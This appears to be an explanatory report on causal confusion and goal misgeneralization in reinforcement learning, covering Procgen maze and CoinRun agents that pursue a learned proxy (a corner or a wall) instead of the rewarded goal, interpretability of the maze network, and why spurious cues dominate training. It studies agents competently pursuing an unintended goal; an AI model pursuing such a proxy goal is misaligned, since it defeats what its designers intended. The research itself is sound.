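# Causal confusion in offline reinforcement learning: how skewed training data teaches agents to rely on the wrong cue

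## Background: an agent that goes to the usual corner instead of the goal

Causal confusion occurs when a trained agent acts on something that merely accompanied success in its training data, and so goes wrong when that thing no longer accompanies success. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a maze, where a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the one piece of cheese. The agents learned only from recordings of 6,000 episodes (complete runs through a maze) with the cheese in the top-right corner and 200 with the cheese in a random place.

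When the cheese is somewhere else, such an agent still gets around the walls and avoids dead ends. At some square, the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner split. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studies a closely related agent, calls this the decision square. The confused agent takes the route to the corner.

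The maze comes from Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates each new level. The paper that introduced it, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes mazes of 3 by 3 up to 25 by 25 squares and a mouse that can move up, down, left or right. At every step the agent receives a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which contains the mouse, the cheese and the entire maze, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022). The agent therefore has the information it needs to find the cheese but relies on the wrong part of it.

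Either of two rules, "go to the cheese" or "go to the top-right corner", would explain almost everything in the recordings. Both rules lead to the same path in the 6,000 fixed-goal episodes. They can differ only in the 200 varied-goal episodes, about 3% of the total, and even there the cheese will occasionally be in the corner by chance. The corner is a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the reward but doesn't cause it.

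### Learning from a recording

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The state *s* is the situation at one moment (here, the picture of the maze) and the action *a* is what the agent does next. A policy, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

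The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, cheese at step 20 is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2, and cheese at step 40 is worth about 6.7, so the shorter path has the higher return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Usually the agent gathers its own experience for this by repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting its policy. In offline reinforcement learning, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it, the algorithm instead receives a static dataset and must produce the best policy it can from that. The dataset is made up of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward that followed and the next state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this definition and gives the usual reasons for learning offline, which are that exploration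 can be expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical. Levine and colleagues discuss medicine as one example. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already have records of what physicians did and how the patients fared.

Behavioural cloning is simpler and doesn't need the rewards. It trains a network to predict which action the expert took given each recorded observation, then uses that network as the policy. Cloning is the most basic form of imitation learning, and it assumes that the recorded behaviour is worth copying. Offline reinforcement learning can also learn from mediocre behaviour, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, because it can use the rewards to identify which parts worked well.

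Neither method can try out actions during training. A mouse that could do so might walk to an empty corner, collect nothing and adjust. An offline learner can learn from such walks only if they are in the recordings, and recordings of a competent mouse will contain few of them, because a competent mouse goes to the cheese. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as a problem of answering "what if" questions. To do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy has to depart from it somewhere, but the data contain only the results of actions that were actually taken.

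### The brake light

The standard example of causal confusion comes from driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) presents it as an illustration before turning to experiments. In the example, two models learn to imitate the same human driver. Model A receives the camera image with the dashboard visible, including an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both models fit the recorded drives well, but only B drives properly on the road, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on. De Haan and colleagues treat this worse performance with more information as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

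The light and the braking are correlated: where one occurs, the other nearly always does. For the light to be a *cause* of braking, more would have to hold. Switching it on would have to make the driver brake. Reaching in from outside to set a variable like this is an intervention, and the notation for it is do(·). Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, write the difference for the brake light as follows:

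P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake), which is far below 1

For example, the driver might be braking in one video frame out of ten, but in almost all of the frames where the light is on. If the light were wired to a separate switch and turned on at random moments, she would be braking at only about one in ten of those moments, her usual rate, because she ignores the light. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, using sailors and scurvy. Conditioning on fruit means looking at the sailors who happened to eat fruit, whereas intervening means looking at a crew in which everyone has to eat it.

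The light comes on only after the driver presses the pedal, but it still helps to predict braking because braking lasts for more than a moment. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes and the light comes on. A fraction of a second later, the pedestrian is still there, the driver is still braking, and the camera picture now includes the lit indicator. The pedestrian causes both the light and the continued braking. A common cause like this is called a confounder. It makes two things correlate although neither causes the other.

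Papers differ on what they count as the confounder. De Haan and colleagues include both the previous state and the previous action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) singles out the hazard on the road. *GABRIL* (2025) retells the example with a traffic light as the true reason for braking. These differences don't matter for this report.

When model A drives, it brakes only if the dashboard light is on, but the light comes on only when the car brakes. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the car keeps going.

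In the maze, the intervention is to move the cheese. The reward moves with it and the corner no longer yields any, which shows that the cheese was the cause. Gupta and colleagues generalize this: if X and Y are both present whenever a reward arrives, but only Y causes it, an agent may credit X and Y jointly. The correlation in the maze exists because the experimenters put the cheese in the same corner 6,000 times, not because of a pedestrian as in the earlier example.

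### Why a good test score can hide the fault

Both agents run into trouble only when the situations they meet in use differ from those in training, which is called a distribution shift. In the maze, the shift happens when somebody moves the cheese. The driving model causes the shift itself. During training, a human controlled the brake and therefore the light. Once the model takes over, the frames it sees depend on its own earlier actions, so the old link between the light and braking no longer holds, but pedestrians are still a reason to brake. De Haan and colleagues therefore argue that only a policy relying on the true causes of the expert's actions can be fully robust to such shifts.

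Even a policy that relies on no spurious cue can suffer from the shifts it creates. Levine and colleagues present a bound from earlier work by Ross and colleagues. Suppose a cloned policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in states like the recorded ones, and an episode lasts H steps. A single mistake can carry the policy into states that the recording does not cover, where nothing limits its error rate and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Since a first mistake can happen at any of the H steps and lead to up to H mistakes in total, the expected number of mistakes can grow as H²ε. If an expert could also label the states that the policy itself reaches, the number would grow only as Hε. For an episode of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, leaving aside a constant, the first rate gives 100 mistakes (one at every step) and the second gives one. A policy that relies on the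 brake light can fail without a chance mistake, because its cue stops working as soon as the policy controls the pedal.

The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test, which scores the model on data kept out of training. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but it does little against causal confusion, because the held-out data comes from the same source and contains the same coincidence. A random tenth of the maze episodes is 620 episodes, of which on average about 600 will have the cheese in the corner and 20 will have it in a random place. A policy that always heads for the corner then has the right destination at least 97% of the time, and anyone reading the score would probably attribute the other 3% to ordinary error. A policy that relies on the brake light would not show even those errors, because the light is on during braking in the held-out frames just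 as it was in the training frames.

The test method also matters. Open-loop evaluation shows the model recorded observations and compares its predicted actions with the recorded ones. The predictions don't affect what the model sees next, because every frame comes from the recording. Model A can read the correct action off the light, because the human driver has already switched it on in every braking frame. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy act and scores what happens. Gupta and colleagues warn that causally confused models can look good on open-loop measures and then fail catastrophically in the real world.

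Closed-loop evaluation exposes the driving model's error at the first pedestrian, but it would barely, if at all, expose the maze agent's. If that agent runs freely in new mazes where the cheese is placed in the same proportions as in the recordings, it will still find the cheese nearly every time. The evaluator also has to move the cheese, and so has to suspect beforehand that the agent relies on the corner. Gupta and colleagues could do this because they had planted the cue themselves, and they scored mazes with the usual goal separately from mazes with a random goal. With a dataset that nobody designed, it is much less obvious what to move.

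### The name, and two failures it is easy to mistake for this one

The term "causal confusion" comes from the titles of a paper published by de Haan and colleagues in 2019 and its earlier workshop version, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2018). The text of the 2019 paper instead uses "causal misidentification", meaning that "cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions", but later authors mostly kept the term from the title. The original definition covers only copied actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can also be wrong about what causes the reward, and Gupta and colleagues use "causal confusion" for that too. In this wider sense, causal confusion is a policy's reliance on something that correlates with the right action or with the reward but causes neither.

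The designers of the maze specified the reward correctly, since the mouse receives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching an empty corner. If they had rewarded it for reaching the top-right corner, an agent standing there would be doing what they asked, and they could fix the problem by changing the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who built the maze with the cheese always in the corner, stress in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training on an objective does not guarantee an agent that pursues it.

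The confused mouse finds its way through a maze it has never seen but goes to the wrong place, whereas an incompetent mouse gets stuck in dead ends wherever the cheese is. Langosco and colleagues call the first failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous because incompetence only leads to accidents, while a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

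Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization overlap but are not the same. Causal confusion concerns the cues a policy relies on, while goal misgeneralization concerns the goal its behaviour pursues. The maze agent shows both. Model A is causally confused because it relies on the dashboard, but its failure to brake is hard to describe as competent pursuit of any goal.

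## What agents learned when the goal was always in one place

The corner maze predates the offline experiments that use it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Evan Hubinger with the idea of a navigation task in which the goal's location could serve as a proxy for the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues then built such a task by modifying the Procgen maze. Their agents learned online, by playing the game themselves and receiving a correct reward.

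Exploring the training mazes could not teach an agent that the corner itself was worth nothing. The cheese was always in the corner, so the agent never found the corner empty. Exploration can only distinguish two explanations if they make different predictions somewhere in the environment.

The agents in the Procgen experiments all had the same design. A convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, processes the game image and feeds two outputs: an actor, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used online algorithm, normally for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. An agent can't succeed across so many different levels by memorising routes.

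### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is another Procgen game. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent was good at reaching the end of these levels. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

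An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end hit the visible coin more often than this baseline, so the coin did slightly influence its behaviour.

They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A 2% share greatly improved goal generalization, and larger shares helped further. That figure doesn't transfer directly to other tasks, because the offline maze agent still went to the corner even though about 3% of its episodes had a varied goal. The 2% share also amounted to 2,000 of 100,000 levels, ten times the number of varied-goal episodes in the offline maze.

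The maze experiment gave the same result as CoinRun. After training with the cheese in the top-right corner, the agent ignored cheese in other places and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also weakened the link between the cheese and the corner by placing the cheese at random within a square region there and increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising because even in a region of size 5, an agent that walks to the exact corner will usually miss the cheese by a few squares.

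In a third game, Keys and Chests, the proxy is a kind of object. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and it made sense to collect them all. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right of the screen.

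A key helps cause the reward as long as a chest is left to open, whereas the corner never does. The agent in Keys and Chests has therefore overvalued a real means to the reward. This is goal misgeneralization, but it fits the label "causal confusion" less well than the corner maze does.

### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define a wrong goal using two reward functions. The intended objective, R, is the one used in training. The behavioural objective, R′, is the one the agent appears to optimise in the changed environment. In the maze, R rewards reaching the cheese and R′ rewards reaching the corner.

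The word "appears" needs a test, and they take one from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent took. One is that the path came from an agent pursuing some goal, and the other is that it came from a "device", a policy that doesn't optimise anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the probability given to each goal R or device d before seeing the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agent(τ) is on average greater than p_device(τ). The same calculation also gives a probability for each candidate goal, so it can indicate which wrong goal the agent is pursuing.

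The researchers tested this definition on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, the probability of an agent was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a familiar route, it was 0.07. The researchers generated these paths from simple rules, so the test shows that the definition can separate the two failures when they are clear-cut. They acknowledge that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in a large environment. In the Procgen games, they judged which failure had occurred by watching what the agents did.

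Shah, Varma and colleagues give a broader definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that isn't limited to reinforcement learning. They also require that the model still be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the intended task well. Otherwise they would call it a failure of capability.

In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert in the same environment visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability.

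Another example involves no reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in each of which the model asks for the unknowns before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked what 6 was before answering.

Both definitions concern the agent's behaviour and don't require it to represent a goal internally. Several goals can usually explain the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end.

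### The critic and the actor learned different cues

To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic. Its output estimates the value of a state, which is the expected return from that point on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the agent is now in s]

They compared this number across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, even though it was the only source of reward in the game.

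The researchers also produced attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They acknowledge that these maps alone don't rule out the coin having some influence. The comparison with and without a coin is better evidence because it tests the coin's effect directly.

The actor had learned something different from the critic. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had been pursuing the highest estimate, it would have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

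During training, the critic predicts reward, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to more reward than predicted. After training, only the actor chooses actions. In ordinary levels, "go right" and "go to the wall" looked the same because the wall stopped the character. The actor and critic could therefore learn different rules without losing any reward, even though they share most of one network.

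Inspecting value estimates can give the wrong answer about an agent's goal. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates would have suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall. That is closer to the agent's actual goal than the coin is, but it still doesn't predict what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues add that a mismatch between the critic's estimates and the agent's behavior could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

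### Colour against shape

Location is easy to identify as the misleading cue because the researchers deliberately built it into the maze. In another version, Langosco and colleagues removed that cue by putting the goal, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place. At test time, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. It had apparently learned to seek the color rather than the shape, though training had given it no reason to prefer either.

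Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the reason to how computers store images. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses the red channel will also detect a red line, while one that uses the green channel will hardly detect a red line but will detect a yellow gem.

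They tested this in mazes of 5 by 5 squares without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes and let them train over 1,000 agents. When they replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and which levels it trains on.

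The colour channel is only part of the explanation. On black backgrounds, the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, which would have been hard to predict. The original test also had a more basic problem, because shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

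Brown and Young (2026) more recently found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents, some with one goal and others with two in succession, to reach objects of various colours and shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape mostly had more influence than colour, as others have found for convolutional networks.

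They also tested whether these choices were coherent. Each object got a score for each agent, and the scores had to predict the choices through

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This rules out circular preferences, in which an agent favours A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training never presented two goals at once, so nothing forced the agents to be consistent.

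The goal from the first stage of training often still influenced agents after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to rely on it more, and they learned to rely on the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Once an agent uses a feature that works, further training does less to teach it another.

Brown and Young used only one random seed per agent. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, any single agent's preferences are weak evidence, although a pattern across 108 agents is harder to attribute to chance. The disagreement over colour and shape suggests that neither preference holds in general. Which feature an agent picks seems to depend on details such as how the objects are drawn and which channels they occupy, so a designer who knows only the task and the reward can't predict it.

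### Inside an agent that goes to both places

Mini and colleagues took 15 maze networks from Langosco and colleagues, one for each size of cheese region from 1 to 15, and focused on the one trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the usual region, which left 5,239 runs in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

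The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest it mostly went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither. So it had learned to go to the cheese and also to go to the corner.

Mini and colleagues tested whether they could predict the agent's choice from the maze. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model with only three distances as inputs was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not seen. The inputs were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

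The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a surprising predictor. For an agent seeking early reward, the number of steps should matter, and cheese just behind a long wall may be many steps away. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing nearby cheese triggers cheese-seeking. But the effect is small, since the model is still right 81.7% of the time without this input. Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowers accuracy much further, to 75.9%. The researchers are more confident about the effect of the number of steps than about that of the straight-line distance.

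The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has turned the picture into 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw high values at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

A pattern like this could be a by-product that the agent never uses, so the researchers tested its effect by resampling. In a run on one maze, they replaced the values of the 11 channels with values from a run on a second maze, then checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% should be close to zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese, so they evidently carry something else as well, but the position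 accounts for most of their effect.

A stricter version of the test gave weaker results. Averaged over all free squares in 30 mazes, copying the cheese-tracking channels from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Both changes were larger than the corresponding figures for 11 randomly chosen channels, 0.54% and 0.60%. The averages are presumably low because the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction from most squares.

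Mini and colleagues could steer the agent by setting one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network to a high value, as though there were cheese at the matching position. The agent often went there, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found.

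The corner influenced the agent separately from the cheese. The researchers calculated how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was running. The agent then often behaved as if there were no cheese and headed for the corner. They did a similar calculation for the corner, and adding the result made the agent more likely to go there. Both changes worked when applied at the same time. However, subtracting the corner change did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

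The agent can thus use both cues, and the context determines which one it follows. This fits its training, where heading for the top right brought it close to the cheese in every maze, but it had to locate the cheese to cover the last few squares. The networks trained with a region of size 1 or 2 had little need to locate the cheese, and they did not pursue it outside the top-right area.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up on the same network, traces the conflict to a later stage. The author found a channel, number 121, whose activity is high when the agent should go up. The author then looked at decision squares in large mazes where this activity was high. With the cheese in its usual region, as in training, the path to the cheese led up in 99.5% of 1,000 cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the cheese was up in only 39% of cases and the corner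 was up in the other 61%. The agent still went up in 95% of these cases.

Switching this channel off in 15-by-15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the agent's success rate at finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel affects the agent's movements. The test favours switching it off, though, because an agent that starts at the bottom left seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right. The author suggests that many such components each favour a direction and that the agent moves in the direction with the larger total.

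### How far the findings carry over

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that plays the Procgen game Heist, where it has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. The first layer of its network had channels that each detected one kind of object, such as blue keys. In later layers, the keys and the gem all activated the same channels, at different strengths.

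In a maze without locks, where the order of the keys no longer mattered, this agent still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same constant to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze. Channels midway through the network that are devoted to one object, like the 11 that track the cheese, may therefore be specific to a game with only one kind of object to reach.

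A readable policy makes a wrong rule easier to spot. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy as a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The policy was trained on a small grid with the goal always in the top right and lava always in the same place. The tree showed that the policy solved this exact layout without having learned the general goal, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. After training on randomised layouts, it solved them. The paper calls the original failure goal misgeneralization, but by the definition of Langosco and colleagues, an agent that gets stuck has lost its capability. Training on a single layout had not required the agent to learn a general capability.

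Finding the goal's position inside a network also doesn't show that the agent uses it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity located the goal in a grid world to within two squares on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. *Searching for Goals* tested whether changing the network could redirect an agent in the survival game Craftax. Steering the agent with directions that such classifiers had learned did not make it pursue other goals, but transplanting some of the network's weights was more successful. The maze work gives stronger evidence that the agent uses the goal's position, because Mini and colleagues changed the network's activity and saw the agent change course.

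*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) also describes a maze agent with a bias towards the top-right corner. But the detailed account of how the two cues compete comes from a single network, in mazes of at most 25 by 25 squares. It was trained online with PPO, on mazes where the cheese was always near the corner. An offline agent that learns from 6,000 fixed-goal episodes and 200 varied-goal ones gets data that follow a much stricter rule, with a few clear exceptions.

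## Why a mostly reliable cue wins during training

The goal's position varies in only 3.2% of the episodes in the offline maze dataset, so a policy that always goes to the corner misses very little reward. A training method that stops at a nearly optimal policy may never correct this error.

Offline methods learn from single steps rather than whole episodes, so an even smaller share of the data distinguishes the two rules. If half of the steps in a varied-goal episode come before the decision square, and all episodes are about equally long, only 1.6% of the recorded steps support "go to the cheese" over "go to the corner".

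The small share of steps on which the corner rule fails doesn't fully explain why the agent learns that rule. The cheese rule works on those steps too, so a learner that had to fit all of the data with one of the two rules would end up with the cheese rule. The outcome also depends on which cue training picks up first and how much error that cue leaves for the second to correct.

### One junction, two cues

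Take a single junction where one path leads towards the corner and the other leads away from it. A simple model computes the probability that "towards the corner" is the right answer:

P(towards the corner) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w_c × 1 + w_g × g

The corner cue always has the value 1, because the corner is always in the same place. The goal cue *g* is +0.2 if the cheese lies towards the corner and −0.2 if it lies the other way. Its magnitude is small because the cheese's position is harder to read from the pixels than a fixed position. The right answer is "towards the corner" in 96.8% of cases, so the corner cue is wrong 3.2% of the time, while the goal cue is never wrong.

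Training starts with both weights, w_c and w_g, at zero. It repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The gradient shows how strongly the data push on each weight. For this model, it is the average of the prediction error times the value of the cue. At the start the model gives every answer a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 everywhere:

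Corner cue: 0.968 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.032 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.468

Goal cue: 0.968 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.032 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Every case raises the goal weight, but only slightly. The rare cases where the cheese lies away from the corner lower the corner weight, but there are too few of them to offset the rest. The corner weight therefore grows almost five times as fast as the goal weight. It would still grow faster at first even if the cheese lay towards the corner in only 61% of cases.

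Now suppose that the corner weight has reached 3 and the goal weight is still 0. (In a real run the goal weight would be about 1 by then, but zero keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| | At the start | Corner weight 3, goal weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "towards the corner" | 50% | 95.3% |
| Loss in a common case | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Loss in a rare case | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| Rare cases' share of the total loss | 3.2% | 67% |
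| Gradient for the corner weight | 0.468 | 0.015 |
| Gradient for the goal weight | 0.10 | 0.015 |

The rare cases now account for about two thirds of the loss, and the goal weight is growing as fast as the corner weight. If the goal weight stayed at zero, the corner weight would stop growing at ln(0.968 / 0.032) = 3.41, where the gradients from the common and rare cases cancel.

The data do eventually correct the model, but slowly, because both gradients have become very small. The model gets a rare case right only when 0.2 × w_g is larger than w_c. With a step size of 1, the corner weight reaches about 3 after 50 steps. The model starts getting the rare cases right only after roughly 1,000 steps, when the corner weight has fallen back to about 2 and the goal weight has passed 10. The average loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13 in the first 50 steps, then takes the other 950 to reach 0.04. Accuracy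 stays at 96.8% from the first step until the model gets the rare cases right.

### Early stopping

Anyone watching that accuracy would have good reason to stop training at step 100. Early stopping, which means ending training once the score no longer improves much or the loss is low enough, is standard practice because it saves computing time and limits memorisation. In the junction example, it leaves the model still relying on the corner.

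Gupta and colleagues note that earlier work on causal confusion, mostly in imitation learning, stopped training once the loss was low enough. They suggest that high loss on the rare cases may start to affect training once the loss on the common cases is close to zero. Their agents did become less confused as training with uniform sampling continued, but the researchers warn that early stopping limits how useful this is in practice.

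*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proves that linear classifiers can be slow to stop relying on a spurious feature. Its task has the same structure as the junction example: one feature always matches the label, and the other matches it with probability *p*. With infinite training, the classifier's weight on the second feature becomes negligible relative to its weight on the first. In finite time *t*, however, the ratio of the second weight to the first shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, and it shrinks more slowly when the second feature is more strongly correlated with the label.

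For *p* = 0.968 and features of equal size, their lower bound implies that the spurious weight is still at least a tenth of the true weight at *t* = 8,500. As in the junction example, the first updates build up the spurious weight while the errors are large, and the gradients shrink before the rare cases can undo this. The corner weight in that example levels off at about 1.7 while the goal weight continues to grow.

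Nagarajan and colleagues also tested whether frequency alone has this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new information, but the networks trained on the lopsided set relied more on the cue. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals.

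### Simplicity bias

The junction example assumes that the goal cue is weak. The usual justification is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to find simple functions and learn simple features first. A maze agent has to find its way around walls whichever rule it follows, but to follow the cheese rule it must also find a small object that can be anywhere.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when the spurious feature gets ahead early on:

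β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the true feature, and α is the share of cases in which they agree. With the junction's values, the left side is 1 × 0.936 and the right side is 0.2, so the condition holds. When it holds, the model's loss on the rare cases first rises above its starting value of ln 2, or about 0.69. At the junction, it rose to 3.05. Training therefore makes the model worse at the cases that could correct it.

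The proof covers only networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights (the neural tangent kernel regime). But Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order of learning in an ordinary image network. They trained it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The network's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

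A newer proof covers a small network that learns its own features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) use a label that depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither input alone helps predict it. A third input matches the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. They train a network with two layers of weights using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of data.

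At first, the network's responses to the true and spurious features both grow exponentially, but the response to the spurious feature has a large head start. It soon determines nearly all predictions and then suppresses the growth of the other response. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network then gets almost every rare case wrong, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the spurious feature were absent.

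This proof requires the rare share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed share like the 3.2% in the maze. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified model of a single neuron. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough rare share, the true feature caught up. The network still retained the spurious feature, and ended up with separate groups of neurons for the two. The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined looks similar in this respect, since they could change the influence of the cheese and the corner separately.

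In the single-neuron model, growth of the spurious feature stops at the same log-odds as at the junction, ln((1 − λ) / λ). The true feature then grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ) / λ)

This gives 0.21 for a rare share of 3.2% and 0.09 for a rare share of 1%, so the true feature takes more than twice as long to catch up with the smaller share.

The training algorithm partly determines how strong the bias is, and a strong bias isn't always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with a newer algorithm, Muon, on images of digits that also contain a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature and SGD did better. When the pixel was bright, SGD mainly learned the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both features at the same time.

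### Gradient starvation

At the junction, the gradient for the goal weight fell from 0.10 to 0.015 once the corner weight had reached 3, although the goal cue was as informative as ever. The common cases account for the whole drop. Their contribution fell from 0.097 to 0.009 because the model was already getting them right, so most of the examples that could have taught it about the cheese now had little effect. The contribution of the rare cases rose only from 0.003 to 0.006.

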